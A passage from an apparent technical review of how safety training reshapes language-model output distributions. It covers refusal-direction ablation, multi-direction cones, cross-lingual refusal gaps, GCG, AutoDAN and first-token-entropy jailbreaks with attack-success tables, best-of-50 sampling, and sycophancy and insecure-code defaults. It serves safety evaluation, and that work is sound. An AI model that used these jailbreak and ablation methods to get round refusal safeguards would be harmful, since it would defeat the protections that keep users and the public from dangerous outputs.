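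Arditi and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B answer harmless instructions, then measured how well the modified model predicted those answers. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.018, so each token became about 2% less likely on average. Over 200 tokens, that makes the exact text about 37 times less likely, although the two models' answers to harmless requests read almost the same.

### Suppressed or erased

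Training can make harmful answers rare by lowering either factor in the earlier decomposition, written here with all compliant openings grouped together:

P(harmful answer) = P(comply) × P(harmful content | comply)

Suppression makes the model less likely to comply with a harmful request, though it could still produce the content. Erasure makes the model fail to produce the content even when it complies. Either can leave harmful answers equally deep in the low-probability tail, but only suppressed answers return to the centre when something makes the model comply.

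The removal experiment is strong evidence for suppression. Subtracting the refusal direction removes information from the activations and adds none about how to carry out the request, so whatever the modified model writes about the topic must come from parameters that safety training left in place.

Two further checks by Arditi and colleagues support this. The modified Llama-3-8B could still repeat its usual refusal sentence when asked, so the change hadn't simply blocked those words. In four base models, harmful instructions already produced activations along the chat model's refusal direction, while harmless ones did not. Safety training seems to have linked refusals to a distinction already present in the base models.

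The evidence is weaker for content that requires expertise. The judge, Llama Guard 2, labels an answer safe or unsafe without checking whether it would work. A modified Gemma-7B responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless mixture of kitchen ingredients. Writing a defamatory article takes little more than compliance, but a model can comply fully with a technical request and still lack most of the knowledge that would make its answer dangerous.

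### An intervention creates a new distribution

The 85% applies only to the modified model. The original model could have put almost any probability below one half on harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that the harmful answer was already the centre of the distribution, with a thin layer of refusal on top.

Suppose one model complies with a request 1% of the time and another complies once in a billion answers. If removing the refusal direction raises both rates to 99%, the experiment gives the same result for both models. But in 10,000 ordinary answers, the first model would comply about 100 times and the second almost certainly never would.

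In the reverse intervention, Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to a Gemma model's activations, and the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal had become the greedy answer, but that doesn't show that the model's ordinary distribution was centred on refusing yoga questions.

The algebra also suggests that the modified model is, in a sense, answering a different prompt. The removal changes the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations from μ − ν, which is r, to

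r − (r̂ · r) r̂ = r − r = 0

The two averages therefore become identical at the layer and position that supplied r. This holds exactly if the change is made only there. The model then processes a harmful request more like a harmless one. Its answer is evidence of what it can write, but not direct evidence of how often it would have written it without the change.

Measuring the original distribution takes plain samples or, as in Angell and colleagues' method, steered samples with weights that correct for the steering.

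### Several directions work better than one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later found that refusal depends on more than one direction (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025). They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of averages, and found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding a few basic ones in non-negative amounts. Removing any single direction in the cone tends to reduce refusals.

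Those directions might all act on one mechanism even though they are at right angles, because later layers can mix what earlier layers kept apart. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions such that removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and they found several. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of them at once steadily raised the attack success rate, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions probably capture different parts of the refusal mechanism.

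Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, removed two to seven related directions together. They divided the activations for 4,000 harmful prompts into 16 regions and drew a vector from the harmless average to each region. An automated search then chose the most effective combination. The table shows some of their attack success rates on HarmBench, with one answer per request:

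| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Several removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Mistral-7B with rerouting | 0.0% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The comparison gives the combinations an advantage, since the search tried up to 512 of them and scored each with a judge. Results also vary a lot between laboratories. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for Llama-2-7B with one direction removed and its system prompt in place. For unmodified Qwen-7B, Arditi and colleagues reported 7.0% and Piras and colleagues reported 43.4%.

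Even so, the Llama-2-7B row shows that a failed intervention does not prove that training erased harmful answers. A tester who removed one direction and saw no harmful answers might have concluded that it had, but removing several directions produced them for more than half of the requests. A successful intervention rules out erasure only for the content it brings out. The last row, where the model had extra training to divert its activations when harmful content appears, also leaves open whether training erased that content.

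### The same direction in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts sharply raised compliance in every language where the models had mostly refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% across the languages. One internal mechanism therefore seems to suppress harmful answers in all of them.

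The figures for unmodified models are more informative about whether harmful outputs are in the tail or the centre. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the English prompts, 29.2% of the Korean ones and 82.9% of those in Yoruba, a West African language. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba. Compliance was therefore in the tail for most English requests and at the centre for most Yoruba ones. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel, but that activations for harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, so the refusal signal is weaker.

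These rates measure only compliance, and the models may write worse instructions in Yoruba than in English. The judge also read machine translations of the answers. Still, a safety test in English could measure a tiny probability of harmful output for a request that the same model usually answers in another language.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents, and noted that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" as much as for refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a separate direction for harmfulness. Steering a model along this direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful. When steered along the refusal direction, the model tended to refuse without changing its internal assessment of whether the request was harmful.

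The separation also remains after fine-tuning. Training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build a detector that did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier. A model's activations can still mark a request as harmful even when harmful answers are at the centre of its output distribution, so a safeguard that reads the activations could catch the request whether those answers are likely or unlikely.

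The signal may not survive every attack. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreak prompts suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model writes its first token. The paper proposes fine-tuning that links the two directions, so that a model that detects harm also refuses.

Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised string of tokens that made Qwen-1.8B comply to 128 harmful instructions. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions, whereas random strings of the same length left them high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. They tested only one string on one small model, but Wollschläger and colleagues found something similar for one of their independent directions. Prompts optimised to suppress that direction succeeded 36% of the time,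 about as often as removing it did.

### What optimised prompts change

Most attackers can change only a model's prompt, not its activations. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, tracks how the distribution of answers changes as five automated attacks refine their prompts. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests and four models, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 without truncation, and had a judge score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1.

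The scores fall into two or three clusters. Refusals score below 0.1. Answers that score between about 0.3 and 0.5 comply but are incomplete or miss the point. Answers that score above 0.5 are mostly harmful. An answer like the kitchen recipe belongs in the middle cluster.

Beyer and colleagues looked most closely at GCG, an attack that adjusts a string of added tokens to make a compliant opening more likely. As GCG proceeded, refusals became rarer, but the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals stayed almost constant in three of the four models. *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes such attacks as moving probability mass from refusals towards harmful modes. In terms of the product above, the attack raises P(comply) and leaves the other factor roughly unchanged. If half of a model's compliant answers are harmful, raising compliance from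 40% to 70% raises the harmful mass from 0.20 to 0.35.

A GCG variant that rewards harmful content directly gave nearly the same curves as standard GCG, which rewards a compliant opening and ignores what follows. The standard objective therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, and the researchers have no explanation for the similarity. The only model whose harmful share of non-refusals changed during the attack was a Llama-2-7B with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, as one might expect of a model that has learned to back out after a compliant start.

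The average harmful share among non-refusals could stay stable even if the share for some requests changes. Early on, most non-refusals come from requests the model readily answers, and requests it resists are added later. If the later requests have a lower harmful share, the share for the earlier ones could rise while the average stays the same. Tracking the same requests from start to finish would show whether this happens.

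The other attacks changed the distribution less. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts as they ran. AutoDAN starts from handwritten templates that already work well on ordinary chat models, and refining them added little. Part of the success that researchers credit to prompt optimisation therefore comes from a good starting template or from taking more samples.

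### Fifty answers instead of one

The attack success rate rose steeply when Beyer and colleagues allowed 50 answers per request:

| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | AutoDAN, 1 answer | AutoDAN, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 25% | 73% | 61% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 65% | 71% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, recovery-trained | 6% | 37% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 1% | 8% |

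(Circuit breakers are a kind of training that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content.)

The share of requests that get a harmful answer on a single draw estimates the average harmful mass across requests. Under AutoDAN, this share is 71% on Llama-3.1-8B, or 57% after correcting for the judge's false flags, so harm is at the centre on average. Under GCG, the average is about a third, but the harmful mass varies widely between requests. If every request had a harmful mass of 0.32, all of them would produce a harmful answer within 50 draws, but 35% produced none. For most of those requests, the harmful mass is therefore probably below 0.06. GCG moved harm to the centre for some requests and left it in the tail for others.

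Sampling more answers also changes which model looks safer under GCG. Gemma-3-1B looks safer than Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request and less safe with 50, because its probability of a harmful answer is lower on average but spread over more requests.

Greedy and sampled answers were harmful at similar rates when each request got only one answer. Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single samples were harmful, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.063). A large harmful tail is compatible with these rates. Suppose that 16 requests out of 100 have a harmful greedy answer and a 0.8 probability of a harmful sample, while the other 84 have a safe greedy answer and a 0.015 probability of a harmful sample. One greedy answer per request then gives a harmful rate of 16%, and one sample gives about 14%. With 50 samples per request, about 61% of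 requests produce at least one harmful answer. A greedy test can therefore estimate the average risk of a single sample quite well and still miss most of the requests that would produce a harmful answer under repeated sampling.

### Flattening the first token

Beyer and colleagues also tried an attack that has no harmful answer as its target. It searches for a prompt that maximises the entropy of the model's first token, so that many openings become about equally likely. When a refusal holds nearly all the probability, raising the entropy moves some of it to other openings. Suppose a refusal word has probability 0.97 and three compliant openings have 0.01 each, which gives an entropy of about 0.17. The maximum, about 1.39, occurs when all four have probability 0.25, and the chance of a compliant opening is then 75%.

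The table compares this aim with GCG's usual one. (The figures for the usual aim differ somewhat from those in the previous table, so comparisons are safest within each table.)

| Model | Compliant opening, 1 answer | Entropy, 1 answer | Compliant opening, 50 answers | Entropy, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B, recovery-trained | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |
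| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |

With 50 answers per request, flattening the probabilities of the first token works nearly as well as aiming for compliance, and sometimes better. The harmful answers also begin more like the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests. This fits suppression, in which usable compliant openings rank just below refusal in probability, and the model needs no further push towards harm once it picks one. But the attack's success rates with a single answer are low, so it mostly thickens the tail and seldom moves harmful answers to the centre.

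The recovery-trained Llama-2-7B shows that a harmful tail can have low probability and still extend across many requests. If every request had a 0.016 chance of a harmful answer on each sample, 50 samples per request would produce the 55%. If the chance varied between requests, the average would have to be higher. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recover only from certain kinds of compliant opening, and that the entropy attack brings out other kinds. The true rate is probably below 55%, though, because the judge's false flags add up over 50 answers.

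Plain sampling gives the most direct evidence about the unmodified distribution. Without an attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 46% of the requests within 50 samples and to 65% within 1,000. So for many requests, the attack increased the frequency of a kind of answer the model already gave occasionally. The model with circuit breakers gave far fewer harmful answers under every method. Its low rates could mean that training erased some of the content or suppressed compliance more thoroughly, but we can't tell which from attack success rates alone.

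## Whether safety training moves probability or lowers entropy

If a model can still produce harmful content but seldom does, its training could have changed the probabilities in two ways. It may have moved probability from compliant answers to refusals. Or it may have lowered the entropy of the model's outputs in general, so that whichever answer the base model already favoured now has nearly all the probability. Models' outputs become much less varied in the later stages of training, so the second explanation is worth testing.

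### Tempering and tilting as formulas

Making a model more decisive in this sense is tempering with T below 1:

p_new(y) = p_base(y)^(1/T) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. It cancels out of the ratio between any two answers a and b:

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = [p_base(a) / p_base(b)]^(1/T)

If a is more likely than b in the base model, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, so adjusting the temperature never changes their order.

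Moving probability according to content is tilting:

p_new(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is a positive number that limits how far the rewards can pull the model away from its base version. The ratio is now

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = [p_base(a) / p_base(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

An answer that starts out half as likely as another becomes the more likely of the two if its reward is higher by more than β × log 2, or about 0.69β.

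The tilting formula is the exact solution to a standard training problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically look for the distribution p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β × Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p_base(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of p from p_base. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

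J(p) = −β × Σ p(y) log{p(y) / [p_base(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

The product in square brackets adds up to Z over all answers. Dividing it by Z gives a proper distribution, p*, and the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when p = p*, the distribution given by the tilting formula. Real training only approximates this optimum, and it usually starts from a model already trained on example answers, which then takes the place of p_base.

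Tempering is the special case in which r(y) = β × (1/T − 1) × log p_base(y), so an answer earns reward only for already being likely. Experiments therefore need to test whether training favours answers for their content or only for their existing probability.

### Equal falls in entropy, opposite effects on harm

Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and does something else, such as repeating the question, 10% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that each of these is a single answer. Tempering at T = 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them. Tilting with a reward of −4.6β for compliance and zero for the rest divides the weight of compliance by 100 before rescaling.

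| Distribution | Comply | Refuse | Other | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Tempered, T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Tilted, compliance divided by 100 | 0.015 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Entropy falls by about a third either way, but tempering makes harm more common and tilting nearly eliminates it.

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. A model that refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time has the same entropy as one that does the reverse. Entropy can also rise as a model becomes safer. If a base model complies 95% of the time, refuses 4% and does something else 1%, its entropy is 0.22 nats. If training then divides the odds of compliance by 100 and leaves the ratio of the other two answers unchanged, compliance falls to 16% and entropy rises to 0.86 nats. A fall in entropy therefore can't by itself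 explain why a model became safer.

Narrowing the distribution can still reduce harm if refusals are alike and harmful answers vary. In the earlier toy example of one refusal and a million harmful answers, tempering whole answers at T = 0.5 cuts the total probability of harmful answers from 60% to about 0.0002%. But as the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the base model's most likely answer, so tempering reliably produces refusals only if that answer is already a refusal.

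### How much later training narrows a model

Yang and colleagues measure this narrowing with the branching factor, which would be 12 for a model that chose evenly among 12 tokens at every step.

To estimate it, they sample 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 with top-p truncation (p = 0.9). For short answers, they add up the exact entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. This takes too much memory for long answers, so they use the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote instead. The two measures converge as answers get longer. At each step, the gap between them averages zero, and gaps at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the average gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the answer's length.

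Yang and colleagues found that later training cuts the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and can cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. In the Llama models they analysed, this training had a much larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

A model with a branching factor of 1.2 can still produce harmful outputs. If only two tokens are possible, that branching factor corresponds to probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and the less likely token could begin a compliant response. The top-p rule would even discard that token before the measurement. The branching factor therefore describes the centre of the distribution and would barely change if a rare harmful opening became more or less likely.

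Narrower models are also less sensitive to decoding settings, at least on science questions. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and switched off truncation, accuracy fell by 19% in relative terms for the base Llama-3-70B and by 3% for the chat version. But higher temperatures brought back compliant answers in the safety-trained models discussed earlier, so a model with a small branching factor can still have such answers in its tail.

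The main results come from exam questions, news and story writing, writing with banned words, and continuing random strings, and none of these tasks consists of harmful requests. On story writing, much of the narrowing came from training on example answers. In one published training pipeline, this stage lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to about 2.17. But preference training had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

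### Narrowing as a by-product of a different opening

Yang and colleagues suggest that later training steers a model towards stylistic words, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable continuations the base model already had. To test this, they had the base Llama-3-70B answer general instructions. Whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. The branching factor fell quickly, and most of the supplied words came early in the answer. It fell more slowly on exam questions.

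In this experiment, a changed choice of words causes the narrowing. A short calculation shows how large that effect can be. The entropy of a whole answer is the entropy of the choice of opening plus the average entropy of what follows. Suppose that the text after a refusal opening has 1 nat of entropy and the text after a compliant opening has 50, since compliant answers are longer and more varied. A model that refuses 30% of the time has a total entropy of

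0.61 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 50 = 35.9 nats

If training raises the refusal rate to 98% and changes nothing after the opening, the total falls to

0.10 + 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2.1 nats

Most of the entropy is gone, although training has only moved probability from one opening to another.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues measured variety, not safety. Its smaller model also supplied words wherever the base model was unsure, so the opening may not account for the whole drop in variety. Qi and colleagues tested safety, and found that harmful answers became rare when they gave base models the first words of a refusal.

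The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, including in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. Later tokens therefore become more predictable partly because the model bases each token on the previous ones, with or without safety training.

### What base models do with harmful requests

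Greedy decoding directly tests the narrowing hypothesis. Tempering the next-token probabilities doesn't change which token is most likely at each step, so it can't change the greedy answer. If later training only narrowed the distribution in this way, the base model and its chat version would give identical greedy answers to every harmful request.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested three base models with greedy decoding on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

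The greedy answer therefore changed for at least 42% of the harmful requests, which tempering can't explain. Tempering could explain at most the 48% that the base models already refused. The results of Qi and colleagues support the same conclusion, since their base models gave harmful answers to most requests and the safety-trained versions to almost none.

The size of the 42-point gap is less certain than its direction. Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by looking for common phrases at the start of an answer, which may miss unusual refusals from base models. They also gave some base models slightly different prompts from the chat versions, and base models are very sensitive to such details. In a follow-up check in the post's comments, the older base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though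 many of these refusals, like LLaMA 1's, were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Part of the gap between base and chat models may therefore come from the prompt.

The training data of modern base models also differs from ordinary web text. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and the data for both Gemma and Qwen may include answers from ChatGPT. These differences can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the moralising ones of its chat version.

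Developers can also make the base model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a way to add regular reflections on safety during pretraining. On one benchmark, the attack success rate for base models fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with this method, and to 1.01% with a second version of it. This changes p_base, so later training has less to do.

For Qwen and Gemma, the two newer models, training seems to strengthen a mechanism the base model already has. Adding the refusal direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, even when the direction came from the chat version. Removing it from the base Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals. The same removal failed on the base LLaMA 1, so later training may have changed that model's refusal mechanism more deeply.

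Even where the base model prefers to refuse, narrowing would have to be extreme to make harm rare. Suppose it refuses 60% of the time and complies 40%. Lowering the temperature alone would cut compliance to one in a thousand only at a temperature of about 0.06. At that temperature, stories would lose almost all variety except where options were nearly tied, yet the preference-trained models above still had a branching factor of about 2.2 on stories. Unless training narrows outputs on harmful topics far more than on others, most of the fall in harm must come from moving probability towards refusal, even for these requests.

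### Narrower models that still comply

The converse test is to narrow a model without teaching it to refuse. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained several models on the same 52,000 ordinary instructions with different loss functions. The standard loss sharply narrows the distribution. Their own loss, TOFU, gives more weight to examples that are moderately hard for the model and keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

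They measured variety by the overlap of words and phrases between a model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure safety, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 100 malicious requests and counted those that weren't refusals. The success rates below appear to be averages over all answers. The four models had weak or no safety training beforehand.

| Model | Overlap, before | Overlap, standard | Overlap, TOFU | Attack success, standard | Attack success, TOFU |
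|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 21.3 | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 16.1 | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 | 94.7% | 95.3% |

The standard versions' answers overlap about twice as much as the TOFU versions' answers, but both versions comply almost equally often. This suggests that narrowing a model's answers doesn't produce refusals by itself, because if it did, the standard versions should be clearly safer.

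Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested two models that already had safety training. The narrower versions complied slightly less often with the same malicious requests (54.4% vs. 56.8% for Qwen-3-8B and 49.3% vs. 52.4% for Phi-4), but the narrower Qwen complied more often on a second benchmark (82.2% vs. 79.5%). Any effect of narrowing on these models is therefore small and inconsistent.

A commercial example is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that this instruction-trained model complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. The rate depends heavily on the requests and the judge, since Kapoor and colleagues found no harmful answers from a Mistral-7B model under greedy decoding on JailbreakBench. Mistral hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't say which part of the training left the model so compliant.

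### Where training changes the order of tokens

Tempering keeps tokens in the same order, so any position where the trained model's top token differs from the base model's is evidence of something other than narrowing. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) took answers from chat models and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The top tokens matched at most positions, and the differences were mostly in stylistic words, including safety disclaimers.

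That result doesn't necessarily favour narrowing, because average agreement can be high even when behaviour changes completely. Suppose a chat model gives a 100-token refusal, and the base model's top-ranked token matches it everywhere except at the first two positions, so the agreement is 98%. Without those two tokens, the base model might have written 100 tokens of instructions instead. The comparison doesn't show this because the base model predicts each later token with the chat model's opening already in its context.

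Qi and colleagues found that divergence from the base model was highest over the first few tokens. This is consistent with this account but can't establish it alone, because sharpening a distribution without changing its order also makes it diverge from the base model. Token ranks at the first position of answers to harmful requests would be better evidence, since a refusal word can move from third place to first only through tilting.

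### Tilting by degree of harm

Rewards can also distinguish between degrees of harm. In August 2025, OpenAI described a method it calls safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that it multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = helpfulness × safety

A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1, and a harmless answer gets 1. Safe alternatives and well-explained refusals count as helpful.

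The tilting formula shows what such a reward would do at its optimum. The scores here are invented for illustration, with β = 0.1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Factor exp(r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer with some borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 55 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 403 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

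Most of the gain in probability goes to the safe overview. But the borderline answer's probability also rises 55-fold relative to that of the detailed instructions, so the remaining harmful answers are milder on average. Tempering could produce this pattern only by coincidence, because its effect doesn't depend on how harmful an answer is.

OpenAI's results show this kind of change in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an earlier model with refusal training, could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. If unsafe answers had a total probability of 1% in both models, those that could cause moderate or high harm would have 0.43% in o3 and 0.15% in GPT-5 Thinking.

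The two models also differ in size, data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second pair that differed only in the safety method, and tested it on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers were again less severe. Severity was reported as shares of the unsafe answers, so the severe share could fall merely because a model made more mild mistakes. Human ratings of all answers to 2,000 prompts are evidence against this. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers, while the overall share of safe answers was about the same (90% against 87%).

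### How shifting and narrowing combine

If training shifts a distribution enough to make refusal more likely than compliance, narrowing the distribution reduces compliance further. Tempering at T = 0.5 lowers compliance from 1.5% to 0.04% in the tilted distribution from the first worked example, but raises it from 60% to 78% in the base model.

The shift may be too weak for some requests, for example because the training data contained nothing similar. If the shift lowers compliance only from 95% to 60%, the same narrowing raises it to 69%. The model is still safer than its base version, but less safe than it would be without the narrowing.

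With only two options, complying and refusing, the combined effect is

log-odds of complying after training = (1/T) × (log-odds in the base model − c)

where c is the difference in reward between refusing and complying, divided by β. Experiments could estimate T and c by measuring compliance in a base model and its safety-trained version on the same harmful requests, with the same prompt format. Pure narrowing would give a straight line through the origin with a slope above 1, and a uniform shift would give a line with a slope of 1 that lies below the origin. In practice c will vary between requests, which scatters the points. The most informative requests are those that the base model answers half the time. Narrowing leaves these at 50%, so any fall in compliance has to come from a shift.

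## Harms that are the model's most likely answer

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns requests that a model has learned to refuse, where a refusal competes with the harmful answer for probability. There is usually no such competition when a model invents a fact, flatters a user or writes insecure code, because it is responding to an ordinary request that it wasn't trained to refuse.

Angell and colleagues applied their importance-sampling method to two failures of this kind, sycophancy and hallucination (stating made-up facts). They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions for each failure, with 10,000 plain samples as a check. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. In another, the user calls nine-to-five work outdated and asks whether the model agrees. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the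 failure being tested and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50.

Hallucination was much more common than sycophancy for both models, perhaps partly because the two sets of questions differ in how leading they are. Angell and colleagues note that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing either failure, so these rates apply to provocative questions, not everyday use.

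### How a harmful answer becomes the favourite

A base model learns to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in similar training text. If most programs in that text leave out a security check, the most likely continuation leaves it out too. Secure and insecure code can differ by only a few characters. In an example from *DeepGuard* (2026), the base model builds a system command by pasting the user's text into a string, which lets an attacker add their own commands. A version trained for security passes the same text as a separate item in a list.

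Rewards can have the same effect. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion 30% of the time, and human raters' preference for agreement adds 1.5β to its reward in the tilting formula. The odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the trained model agrees 66% of the time.

When a harmful answer is the model's most likely one, cautious decoding, such as sampling at a low temperature, makes it more common. Suppose a model uses an insecure code pattern with probability 70% and a secure one with probability 30%. At T = 0.5, the temperature formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the insecure pattern to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

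| Decoding | Insecure pattern | Secure pattern |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 60% | 40% |
| T = 1 | 70% | 30% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Truncation can also make harmful outputs more likely when the safe answer is in the tail. For example, if the insecure pattern has a probability of 95% and the secure one 5%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards the secure pattern.

Extra samples now help to find a safe answer instead of a harmful one. In the 70% case, five samples at T = 1 have an 83% chance of including at least one secure program. But this helps only a developer who can tell which program is secure. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't reliably do so for cryptographic code without expert review, so it measures the share of all programs that contain a flaw.

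### False statements

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, compared greedy and sampled answers to factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected six short answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled at T = 0.5, and marked an answer wrong if it didn't match the reference answer.

| Model | Question set | All six wrong | Mixed | All six right |
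|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 30.6% | 3.4% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 29.1% | 3.8% | 67.1% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 31.8% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 64.4% | 4.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 60.1% | 5.3% | 34.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 64.2% | 4.7% | 31.1% |

Around 4% of questions drew a mixture of right and wrong answers, compared with the 97% or so expected if every sample had an even chance of being wrong. For most questions, then, the probability of a false answer must be close to 0 or close to 1. The low temperature exaggerates this split, but for roughly 30% of the questions in one set and over 60% in the other, the greedy answer and every sample were false. False answers to those questions are in the high-probability centre when their probabilities are added together, and the single most likely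 answer is probably false too.

The strict matching rule doesn't explain much of this. Simhi and colleagues read 40 of the answers marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right. However, six wrong answers may differ from one another, because a model that doesn't know the answer may spread its probability over many names.

When Simhi and colleagues changed the style of the prompt, the models also gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, and the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, so a filter that removes only low-confidence answers would miss them.

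Steering the models' activations towards truthfulness corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions the models could otherwise answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly. Changing the probabilities can recover a correct answer the model has learned, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

### Flattery

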